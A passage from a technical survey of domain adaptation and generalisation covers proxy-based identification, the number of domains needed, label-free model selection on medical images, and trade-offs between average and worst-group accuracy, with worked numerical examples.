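0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.135,

so p is 10%. The probability that a patient with both the risk factor and a damaged vessel is sick is therefore 67% in the target hospital, compared with 89% in the source hospital. No target labels were necessary, but the calculation relies on knowing that the damage is an effect of the disease and the risk factor a cause.

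Ng and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied domains make it possible to recover the causes of the class, its effects, and the other causes of those effects as three separate blocks. This requires 2n + m + 1 domains, where n is the number of hidden variables and m is the number of direct links between them in a network of their dependencies, so ten variables with 15 links would require 36 domains. The proof also assumes that the way effects depend on the class changes between domains in only a few respects. Their method beat that of Kong and colleagues by about one percentage point on Office-Home, but that dataset has only four domains, so the result hardly tests the theorem.

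### Proxies for a hidden cause

A hidden common cause can change the relation between input and class even if every mechanism stays the same. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a proxy, a recorded variable that carries indirect information about the hidden cause.

Suppose that among patients with the same scan result, 80% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones are sick. The records do not include age, but they do show who takes a certain medicine, which 90% of the older patients and 30% of the younger ones take.

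| Hospital | Older (not recorded) | Takes the medicine | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Source 2 | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| Target | 50% | 60% | No labels |

The method looks for one number for patients who take the medicine, h₁, and another for those who do not, h₀, whose average equals the share of sick patients in each source hospital:

0.75h₁ + 0.25h₀ = 0.65
0.45h₁ + 0.55h₀ = 0.35

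The solution is h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = −0.1. In the target hospital, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 50%, which is correct. These values form a bridge function from the proxy to the outcome. They are not individual risks, since one is negative. The method does not need to estimate anyone's age.

If the hidden cause has k possible values, this approach needs at least k source domains and a proxy with at least k values, and both must vary enough with the hidden cause. It also needs the proxy in the target domain. If the hidden cause is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a bridge function that fits every source domain exactly but fails in a new one. They expect the error to shrink with more domains if the relations are smooth, and their method worked well in experiments with only two source domains.

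Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, relax the requirement that the proxy distinguish every hidden value. They group the hidden values that produce the same distribution of the proxy, and the source domains then have to mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. In their main example, the proxy is an inspector's estimate of the manufacturing quality of drones, and levels of quality that the inspector cannot tell apart belong to the same group.

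This approach assumes that the changes that matter for the outcome occur between groups. Suppose some of the older patients have a risk of 90% and others 70%, but both kinds take the medicine equally often. If the target hospital has more of the high-risk kind, more patients will be sick, but the proxy will not show it.

Rahiminasab and colleagues tested their method on data from an infant health trial, for which they generated the hidden cause, proxy and outcome. At the largest shift, their method had a squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.110 for the method of Tsai and colleagues, but it also used a few target labels.

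### How many domains and examples are enough

A developer may not need to identify the content if some classifier works acceptably in every domain. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that such a classifier exists and ask how many randomly chosen domains are needed to find one that works in almost all new domains.

The number of domains needed depends on how freely classifiers can succeed in some domains and fail in others. A classifier succeeds in a domain if its error there is below τ − α, and fails if its error is above τ. A family of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, for every subset of them, it contains a classifier that succeeds in that subset and fails in the rest. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters. The number of domains needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic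 factors. The dimension is at most of the order of d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's flexibility.

This guarantee applies to new domains from the same population as the training domains. On Colored MNIST, the digit rule has an error of 25% everywhere, while the colour rule has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training domains. If the error limit is 30%, both rules pass, and minimising the worst training error selects the colour rule. Adding a training domain with reversed colours would rule out the colour rule. If one domain in 20 has reversed colours, developers need 59 random domains for a 95% chance of including at least one. The guarantee does not help if reversed colours first appear after deployment.

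Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, reach a more pessimistic result for classifiers that may return several classes. With two or more features and no restrictions on the domains, no finite number of domains ensures that the performance of linear rules carries over to new domains. An important difference from Dwork and colleagues is that they use a single threshold, with no gap between success and failure. The bound of Dwork and colleagues also grows without limit as the gap α shrinks to zero.

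A finite number of domains is enough if the inputs within each class follow normal distributions whose shape is the same in every domain apart from scale. With two classes and ten features, the formula gives about 5,500 domains, times an unspecified constant, for 95% confidence that the rule fails in at most 10% of domains, and few datasets have close to 5,500.

Each domain also has to contain enough examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

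examples per domain ≥ A/E + B,

where E is the number of training domains, and A and B depend on the accuracy required and the flexibility of the classifiers. If A were 10,000 and B were 500, ten domains would need 1,500 examples each and 100 domains would need 600 each. However many domains there are, the requirement never falls below 500. The derivation drops a positive term, so meeting this requirement is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient.

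Zheng's bound on the error in new domains also includes a term for the difference between the source and target distributions, and more source data cannot reduce that term.

### Which assumptions data can check

Data can contradict some of these assumptions, but others concern variables that nobody observes.

| Assumption | What data can show |
|---|---|
| A feature has the same relation to the class in every domain | Labelled source domains can refute it for those domains; the target needs labels |
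| The source domains mix the hidden groups differently | The distribution of the proxy should differ between domains |
| The proxy reflects every hidden change that affects the outcome | No direct test |
| Side information adds nothing about the class once the content is fixed | No direct test, because the content is unknown |
| The input reveals all the hidden variables, and the domains vary enough to separate content from style | No direct test; counting domains helps only if the number of hidden variables is known |

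In the medicine example, checking the proxy only requires comparing the share of patients who took the medicine in each source hospital. If it was 60% in both, the two equations would have the same left side and could not determine h₁ and h₀. For more complex proxies, Rahiminasab and colleagues measure the effective rank of the estimated distributions, roughly the number of independent ways they differ. They suggest that if a better proxy raises this rank without improving target predictions, the proxy may be missing changes that affect the outcome. But checking whether predictions improve requires target labels.

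Data can sometimes help choose a causal graph. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider the three families of graphs described by Wang and Veitch. Their method compares how far useful features violate each family's independence condition, and gives more weight to the conditions the features can meet. It recovered the true structure in synthetic tests. But they assume that one of the three families is correct and that the domains vary enough to tell them apart. The method also cannot choose between graphs that give identical data, as in Colored MNIST with balanced classes.

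Checking whether the source mechanisms still hold in the target domain requires target labels, but a few can be very informative. In the example by Lin and colleagues, suppose the spurious cue matches the class only 10% of the time in the target domain. If an annotator labels one target example on which digit and colour disagree, the label will match the digit 96% of the time if the digit is the content, and the colour 98% of the time if colour is the content.

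## Whether a robust model can be chosen without labelled test data

A few target labels can show which cue a model should rely on, but developers doing unsupervised adaptation or domain generalisation have none and must still choose a model. Every method has settings, such as the weight on an alignment penalty, and target accuracy can rise and then fall within a single training run, as it did when Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on digits. A project can therefore end with hundreds of candidate models, some of them robust, and no obvious way to tell which ones are.

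Developers normally pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Held-out source data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so this method can favour a model that relies on it. In the earlier Waterbirds example, network A uses only the bird, while network B relies partly on the background. When bird and background match in 95% of the pictures, B is 96% accurate and A is 90% accurate. When they match in half, B's accuracy is 78% and A's is still 90%.

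You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe how researchers had been choosing model settings. Some used the same settings for a whole dataset without explaining where they came from. Others tuned on labelled target data, although anyone with such labels would often gain more by training on them. The organisers of the VisDA contest compromised by releasing a labelled validation set from a third domain. Some researchers still tune with labels. For example, *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) adapts its models on unlabelled target images but reports choosing their settings with a separate labelled validation split.

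### Scores that need no target labels

A validator is a score that ranks trained models for the target domain without target labels. The simplest is source risk, the error on held-out source data.

Importance-weighted validation corrects source risk by giving more weight to source examples that are more common in the target domain. If p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probabilities of an input in the two domains, its weight is p_T(x)/p_S(x). The weighted source loss then equals the target loss:

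Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p_T(x) · loss(x).

In the Waterbirds example, matching pictures get a weight of 50/95 = 0.53 and mismatched ones a weight of 50/5 = 10. Network B misclassifies 2% of the matching pictures and 42% of the mismatched ones, so its weighted error is 0.95 × 0.53 × 2% + 0.05 × 10 × 42% = 22%, which equals its true target error. This validator would choose network A.

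The calculation assumes that the probability of each class given the input is the same in both domains. It also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data, but a duck in a snowfield has no source counterpart to reweight. Large weights also make the estimate unstable. For example, among 1,000 held-out source pictures, the 50 mismatched ones would carry half the total weight.

You and colleagues propose Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which computes the weights from a network's features, because the two domains overlap more there after adaptation. A small classifier learns to tell source features from target features, and its probabilities give

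w = (n_S/n_T) × P(target | features) / P(source | features),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of examples. DEV then reduces the variance by using the fact that the weights should average 1.

However, because DEV uses features, it shares a weakness of alignment. In Zhao and colleagues' example where alignment swaps the classes, source and target features have identical distributions. Every weight is then 1, so DEV, like source risk, estimates a target error of 0% for a classifier that is wrong on every target input.

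Other validators use only the model's behaviour on target inputs. The entropy validator prefers models that make confident predictions, but a model that confidently gives every patient the same diagnosis gets a perfect score. Information maximisation, or InfoMax, also rewards variety:

InfoMax = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

With two classes, a model that always gives the same confident answer scores 0, and one that confidently splits the inputs in half scores 0.69, the maximum. The score doesn't depend on whether the split is correct, so a network that sorts birds by their backgrounds can also score 0.69. If 10% of target patients are sick, a perfect classifier scores only 0.33, less than one that confidently misdiagnoses half of all the patients.

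*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compares eight validators on a million saved models. Two of the three new validators performed best in various settings, but in many cases a simple baseline did best.

### A test on medical images

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (August 2026), Xiong, Gallée and colleagues examined what these scores would achieve in a hospital. They used nine datasets to set up eleven transfers. Five were between collections of brain scans (to detect Alzheimer's disease), four between collections of chest X-rays (to detect pneumonia), and two between different ways of imaging the retina (to detect glaucoma).

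Xiong and colleagues tested ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN, CDAN and an MMD method. They ran each with three weights on its adaptation loss and saved 50 checkpoints (snapshots of the network) per run. Counting repeated runs, they evaluated over 80,000 trained models with 13 validators. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, for which guessing gives 50%.

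The candidates usually included a good model. Oracle selection reached a mean of 84.5%, not far below the 87.5% of networks trained on labelled target data. Selection with the best validator for each transfer reached a mean of 78.2%, and even this overstates how well the validators performed, because identifying the best of the 13 for each transfer required target labels. The largest gap, 10.6 points, was in a transfer to children's chest X-rays, and gaps of 6 to 8 points remained when Xiong and colleagues repeated that transfer with three other network designs.

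A poor choice of checkpoint can cancel the benefit of adaptation. In one transfer between brain scans, selecting checkpoints with InfoMax gave 84.2% accuracy for networks trained without adaptation and 76.2% for networks trained with an adaptation algorithm called MCC, although the best MCC checkpoint reached 89.9%.

Some of the gap is probably luck. Oracle selection chooses the checkpoint with the highest of more than a thousand scores and evaluates it on the same images. The brain datasets had only about 100 validation scans each, so a few checkpoints will have done unusually well on them by chance. But the widest gap occurred on the X-ray datasets, which are much larger.

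### How one validator can rank models in both directions

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues compared each validator's ranking of the checkpoints with their ranking by target accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In one retinal transfer, a validator called BNM had a correlation of 0.88 for checkpoints from the algorithm DALN and −0.42 for checkpoints from ATDOC. The correlation could also change sign when only the datasets changed. With the MMD algorithm, ClassAMI, which checks whether predicted classes match clusters in the features, had a correlation of 0.53 on one pair of brain datasets and −0.51 on a retinal pair.

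The reversal may occur because BNM rewards confident and varied predictions and ATDOC trains on pseudo-labels. Suppose one algorithm's checkpoints rise from 70% to 90% confidence during training, while their accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. A second algorithm's checkpoints show the same rise in confidence, but their accuracy falls from 85% to 75% because the network trains on its own wrong predictions. A validator that rewards confidence ranks the first set correctly and the second set backwards. If developers pool the two sets, it also cannot separate the two most confident models, which differ by ten points in accuracy.

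Pooling the algorithms did cause a problem in one of the study's brain transfers, where source risk had a correlation of 0.57 within a single algorithm and −0.04 across all of them. The pooled figure covers only the ten checkpoints per algorithm that the validator scored highest, and such a narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation. But a hospital would have to choose among those same checkpoints.

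### Combining models or labelling a few scans

Xiong and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, uses each validator to select a checkpoint from each algorithm, then averages the selected models' predictions. The second labels a small part of the target validation set and keeps the checkpoint that performs best on that part. They labelled at most 25 brain scans, or 5% of the validation set for the other types of image. The table shows their results averaged by type of image.

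| Images | Transfers | Best validator | Ensemble | Largest label budget | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 5 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 84.6% | 92.5% |
| Chest | 4 | 77.8% | 72.7% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Retina | 2 | 61.4% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| All | 11 | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The ensemble scored 55.1% on one X-ray transfer, probably because many of the chosen models were poor, and this lowers its average. Over the other ten transfers it averaged 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for the label budget. Unlike the best validator, an ensemble can be used without knowing in advance which score to trust, but a hospital would have to train many models and run them all on every image.

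Using labelled test data to choose a model was the safer option on X-rays but helped little on brain scans. With 25 labelled scans, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to tell many checkpoints apart. At the smallest labelling budget, five scans or 1% of the images, mean accuracy was 74.8%, lower than with the best validator. On retinal images, even the oracle reached only 66.5%, so better selection alone would not make those models useful.

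An ensemble can also serve as a reference for choosing one model. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) treats the ensemble's predictions as labels and selects the checkpoint that agrees with them most. Over seven brain and chest transfers, the selected checkpoints scored 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for the oracle. Agreement is useful when the candidates make different mistakes. If most of them had learned the same shortcut, the ensemble's predictions would reflect it too.

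### Group labels in the tuning of "label-free" methods

Research on worst-group accuracy has the same problem in a less visible form. Like some other methods, Just Train Twice trains without group labels but relies on them to choose settings. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues instead tuned it and two similar methods for average validation accuracy. One of these, CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

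| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods fell below the 72.6% and 47.2% that ordinary training reached when tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, the conditions under which a network memorises its rare examples.

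Many comparisons still use group labels to select models for every method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects all its models by worst-group accuracy, computed with group labels, even for methods designed to work without them. This treats the methods equally, but it does not show how well they would perform for a developer who has no group labels.

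A small labelled set can be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds, and 76.0% with about 60. But the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so even a small sample contains many mismatched pictures. Delzer and Bender usually had two validation images from each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found tuning unreliable even with correct group labels.

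### What can replace the group labels

The substitute for worst-group accuracy that needs the least labelling is worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, it compared several early-stopping rules against an oracle that used test-set group labels. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the oracle's on average, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. On one set of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

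This works when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do in CelebA, where only 15% of people are blond. It fails when a shortcut works equally well for each class. In data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, a rule based only on the background is right for 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds. That rule would score higher than a network that used only the bird and was right 90% of the time. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a spurious correlation but little class imbalance, the two stopping rules did almost equally well, with drops of 1.5 and 1.9 points.

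*Change is Hard* compared training methods on 12 datasets with all group labels withheld, selecting models by worst-class accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 59.9% accuracy on the worst group. Of the two methods that infer groups, Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% and Learning from Failure 52.9%. Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data averaged 66.2%. Much of the published advantage of the two group-inference methods therefore seems to depend on validation data with group labels.

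Developers can also infer groups in the validation set. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) fit a linear classifier to features from a pretrained network, expecting it to rely on the easiest cue. They then group validation images by their true class and this classifier's prediction. For instance, a waterbird misclassified as a landbird is probably on land. Using these groups for both training and model selection, they reached 86.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 86.5% in CelebA, matching or beating Just Train Twice tuned with true group labels.

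The quality of the inferred groups limits this approach. On a set of corrupted photographs, the score from inferred groups correlated at 0.82 with true balanced accuracy. The correlation dropped to 0.69 when Tsirigotis and colleagues trained the whole biased network on the class labels, because such a network can fit every training example, which leaves little information about the groups. Garg and colleagues choose the depth of their classification tree by its accuracy on the groups it has found. This measure's rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA but 0.43 on digits with a rare hidden subgroup, where the tree had mixed that subgroup with other examples.

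Results on Waterbirds may understate how hard it is to choose a robust model. When Jo and colleagues ran their method, POTER, without group labels and selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. But because the validation set is balanced, a model that relies on the scene already has lower average accuracy. Jo and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the validation data resemble the test data.

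### Leaks of test information in domain generalisation

In domain generalisation, the target domain should be unknown until the final evaluation, so any earlier use of it makes a method look better than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, examines two ways this happens.

Oracle selection, which chooses settings using test labels instead of source data, raised accuracy by between 0.07 and 1.26 points on two large image collections. Requiring the same settings to serve three test domains removed 35% to 79% of the gain, since settings that suit one domain may not suit the others. These gains are small compared with the 18 points that IRM gained from oracle selection on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain, so settings with higher source accuracy tend to do worse there. DomainBed's standard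 procedure selects settings on source data, but Yu and colleagues note that researchers could still use test results to decide which range of settings to search.

The other leak is pretraining on ImageNet with its class labels. If an algorithm's accuracy comes from learning across the training domains, updating the whole network should beat updating only the last layer. On Office-Home, however, accuracy was 65.5% when the whole network was updated and 67.9% when only the last layer was. When the network was instead pretrained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, updating the whole network gave 57.3%, compared with 43.4% for the last layer alone. The network had apparently already learned much of what the test required from the labelled pretraining.

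Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with label-free pretraining and, where possible, two test domains at a time. Fishr, third in the old ranking, fell to eighth with one type of network and sixth with another, below ordinary training both times. RSC rose from seventh to second with both types. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, stayed first with both. Pretraining with labels is a leak only if the aim is to compare algorithms, so a developer who wants the most accurate model should use whatever pretraining helps.

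### Predicting which algorithm suits a shift

All these selection methods start from already trained models. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) try to choose the training algorithm beforehand, based on the dataset's properties.

1. Resample an annotated dataset such as CelebA into hundreds of small tasks with different mixtures of spurious correlation, class imbalance and style imbalance.
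2. Train a model on every task with each of five algorithms: ordinary training, group DRO, oversampling, subsampling and logit adjustment, which gives rare groups a wider margin.
3. Record which algorithms come within five percentage points of the lowest worst-group error on each task.
4. Train a selector to predict those algorithms from the task's size, the strength of each imbalance, and how easily a network can pick up the style variable.

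The table gives worst-group error, so lower is better. The selector learned only from CelebA tasks, and MetaShift was new to it.

| Choice of algorithm | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training every time | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Subsampling every time (best fixed choice) | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Selector | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best algorithm for each task (oracle) | 44.9% | 36.4% |

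The selector closed 43% of the gap between the best fixed choice and the oracle on CelebA, and 30% on MetaShift. A decision tree did almost as well as the neural network, and its rules are easy to interpret. It selected subsampling for severe shifts when data were plentiful, logit adjustment for large shifts when data were scarce, and ordinary training or oversampling for mild shifts.

The selector, however, normally needs style labels for the training set in order to measure how strong a spurious correlation is. Jiang and Teney report that it stays accurate with estimated labels, but a developer who has not noticed a camera mark would leave it out of the dataset description given to the selector. The selector also does not choose the settings or when to stop training. Jiang and Teney used the same settings for every run and trained to convergence, reasoning that anyone with suitable validation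 data could have trained on those data instead.

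## How much accuracy to give up for stability

Developers might not want to use a robust model even if they could identify it. A style cue is informative while conditions stay the same, and a classifier that ignores it loses that information. In the tabular tasks described earlier, for example, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both new and familiar domains. Whether stability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely a harmful shift is and how much damage it would do.

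### A calculation with two cues

Suppose a content cue is right 75% of the time everywhere, while a style cue is right 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time after a shift, as in the test domain of Colored MNIST. If the cues err independently within each class, combining them does not raise training accuracy above 85%, because the style cue is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. The choice is therefore between following style and following content.

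Dropping the style cue costs 10 points if nothing changes and gains 65 points if the shift occurs. If p is the probability of the shift, the expected accuracies are

style rule: 85% × (1 − p) + 10% × p
content rule: 75%

and they are equal when p = 10/75, or about 13%. If the shift is less likely than that, the style rule has the higher expected accuracy. The same sum works if p is the share of future cases that come from shifted conditions.

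A milder shift raises the break-even point.

| Accuracy of the style cue after the shift | Content rule wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 75% or more | never |

The break-even point falls when errors after the shift do more harm than errors before it. If they do five times as much harm, perhaps because nobody notices the failure for months, the break-even point for the most severe shift falls to 10/(10 + 5 × 65), or 3%. In practice, the probability of the shift, p, is hard to estimate because the training data contain little information about it.

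### The worst case and the expected mix

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, contrast two objectives. If R_e(f) is the error of classifier f in domain e, a developer can

- minimise the average of R_e(f), with each domain weighted by how common it is;
- minimise the largest R_e(f) over all possible domains.

The worst-case objective does not depend on how likely a shift is, so it selects the content rule even when the shift is very rare. Eastwood and colleagues consider this too conservative, but they warn that a classifier with good average performance can do badly in a large share of domains. As a compromise, they propose minimising the error level that the classifier does not exceed in a share α of domains.

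Suppose that two of 20 hospitals have shifted conditions. The style rule has the higher average accuracy across all 20, at 77.5% compared with 75% for the content rule. With α at 90%, the compromise also selects the style rule, because that rule's error is 15% in 18 of the hospitals, compared with 25% for the content rule. With α at 95%, the shifted hospitals affect the choice, and the compromise selects the content rule.

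In tests on images from 48 new wildlife cameras, the method with α at 99% lowered the average loss from 1.31 to 0.99 and the worst camera's loss from 5.25 to 3.55, so there was no trade-off. On a molecular task, the average loss rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, while the worst domain's loss fell from 16.0 to 7.2. The molecular domains averaged fewer than four examples each, so the worst domain's loss may reflect only a handful of molecules.

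Designers of a screening programme have good reasons to focus on the worst case. Patients at a clinic with an unusual camera gain nothing from high accuracy elsewhere, and a missed disease may stay hidden for years. Designers of a film recommendation system can reasonably focus on the expected mix, since a bad suggestion does little harm and users' choices soon reveal a problem. The speed at which people can detect a failure matters in both cases, so a screening programme that regularly rechecked a sample of diagnoses at every clinic could rely more on style.

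The people who train a model may not know which objective its users would want. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) describes an engineer who has data from European hospitals but doesn't know whether doctors will use the model in Europe or elsewhere. Without judging which conditions to expect, the engineer can rank one classifier above another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution considered possible. In the two-cue example, neither rule can be ranked above the other this way. Singh and colleagues therefore train a model for a range of objectives and let the doctor choose one at deployment. The doctor probably knows more about local conditions than the engineer, but still has to judge how likely a harmful shift is.

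### Using the style cue differently in each domain

Other researchers object to discarding the style cue at all, since reversing it after the shift would give 90% accuracy, as on Colored MNIST.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, argue that features that are invariant across domains can omit useful information. For example, photographs of fish often show the sea and sketches of fish do not, so invariant features omit the sea, although it helps to recognise a fish in a photograph. They prove that if inputs from one source domain carry an amount ε of information about the class that inputs from another lack, then invariant features lose exactly ε. The theorem concerns the source domain, and they acknowledge that the lost information may be irrelevant in the target domain.

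Bui and colleagues' method learns invariant and domain-specific features separately. It trains the domain-specific part by treating each source domain in turn as if it were new. Over the seven DomainBed datasets it averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 67.5% for CORAL. On digits with coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 65.7% with invariant features alone and 89.7% with the full method, but they designed that test so that each class's background in the target matched its background in one of the source domains. On Colored MNIST, where the colour cue reverses, the method scored 52.2% and ordinary training 51.5%. Bui and colleagues say they have no theorem to explain when domain-specific features do harm.

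#### Learning the new relation without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how a classifier can learn the style cue's new relation to the class from unlabelled target data. A content classifier first assigns pseudo-labels to the target images. The method then measures how style relates to the pseudo-labels and corrects for their known error rates. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on classes 0 and 1, then for red images

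P(class 1 | red) = [P(pseudo-label 1 | red) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose red indicated class 1 in training and the pseudo-labels are 75% accurate on each class. If the content classifier puts 30% of the red target images in class 1, the formula estimates that the true share is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 10%. Red now indicates class 0, so the classifier can reverse how it uses the cue.

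The correction requires the content cue to predict the class better than chance and to have the same relation to the class as in training. Content and style must also be independent within each class. On Colored MNIST, adaptation raised the method's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled target data. On PACS, adaptation added two to three points in each domain. On tissue images from different hospitals, the method did no better than other well-tuned methods.

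This approach doesn't give up accuracy for stability, but it still depends on identifying the content correctly. If the supposed content classifier relied on colour, its pseudo-labels would follow colour in the target domain too, and the method would reinforce the source domain's relation between colour and label.

#### When knowing the domain helps

Another option is to give the classifier a description of the domain. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, analyse problems where the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. They prove that a description helps under two conditions:

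- given the input and the description, the most likely class always leads the next by a probability of at least γ;
- for a typical input, two descriptions drawn at random call for different predictions with a probability of at least ε.

The lowest achievable error with the description is then at least γε/2 below the lowest without it.

For example, suppose that "not bad" usually means four stars to 80% of reviewers and three stars to the other 20%, and that each reviewer gives their usual rating 90% of the time and the other rating 10% of the time. If the description reveals the type of reviewer, γ is 0.8 and ε is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about 13 points. The actual gain is 16 points, because always predicting four stars is right 74% of the time and predicting each reviewer's usual rating is right 90% of the time.

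If one rule is best in every domain, a description of the domain cannot lower the minimum error. It may still help a small model, but Zhu and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears as models become more flexible. Their experiments roughly fit the theory.

| Task | Description of the domain | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, as judged by different annotators | Annotator's age, region and so on | 49.1% | 90.5% |
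| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv3 | Phrase such as "a pencil sketch" | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PACS, large DINOv3 | The same | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| PACS, large CLIP | The same | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The gain on sentiment is surprisingly large for a demographic profile. Detailed profiles may have let the model recognise individual annotators from training. On the Amazon reviews, where none of the test reviewers appeared in training, average accuracy rose by only about a point. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile also rose, from 55.1% to 56.4%.

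A model can learn to use a description of the domain only if the relation between style and class varies enough across the training domains. In Colored MNIST, following colour is the best rule in both training domains, so knowing the domain would not change any predicted class, and the model would have no examples from which to learn to reverse that rule.

### Measured trade-offs

Worst-group accuracy can sometimes improve without a fall in average accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies the set of models that cannot improve on either fairness or accuracy without getting worse on the other. A model that is not on this frontier can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. The same idea applies to average and worst-group accuracy.

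The table uses results that Jo and colleagues collected in October 2026. The averages describe data with roughly the training proportions. The last column, calculated from these results as in the two-cue example, gives the extra share of future cases that would have to come from ordinary training's worst group for the special method to be more accurate overall. The true figure may be lower, because the special method may do better on that group than on its own worst group.

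| Dataset and method | Average | Worst group | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 97.3% | 62.6% | |
| Waterbirds, new last layer | 97.0% | 90.2% | 1% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 92.7% | 90.9% | 14% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 89.3% | 83.8% | 27% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 94.9% | 47.7% | |
| CelebA, LEIA | 95.2% | 85.0% | none needed |
| CelebA, POTER | 91.2% | 90.4% | 8% |
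| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 81.5% | 17% |
| CivilComments, ordinary training | 92.1% | 58.6% | |
| CivilComments, LEIA | 90.9% | 72.9% | 8% |
| CivilComments, POTER | 89.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

On CelebA, both ordinary training and Just Train Twice were outperformed on average and worst-group accuracy. LEIA, a 2026 method that makes small adjustments to a network, had slightly higher average accuracy than ordinary training and far higher worst-group accuracy. POTER did better than Just Train Twice on both measures. Choosing between LEIA and POTER meant trading 4 points of average accuracy against 5.4 points of worst-group accuracy. Fitting a new last layer barely lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it by 4.3 points on CelebA. It also used group labels for the training set, while the other special methods in the table used them only for validation data.

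The small losses on Waterbirds make sense because the bird determines the class, apart from labelling errors. A network that recognised every bird would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring the background, so most of the loss comes from the limits of the network and its training data. In the two-cue example, a classifier that uses only content gets a quarter of the cases wrong, and no training method can recover the 10 points without using style.

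Stability can require giving up more accuracy on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, studied patterns that help a network classify images but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. To show that such patterns carry information, they altered each training image just enough for a network to mistake it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing.

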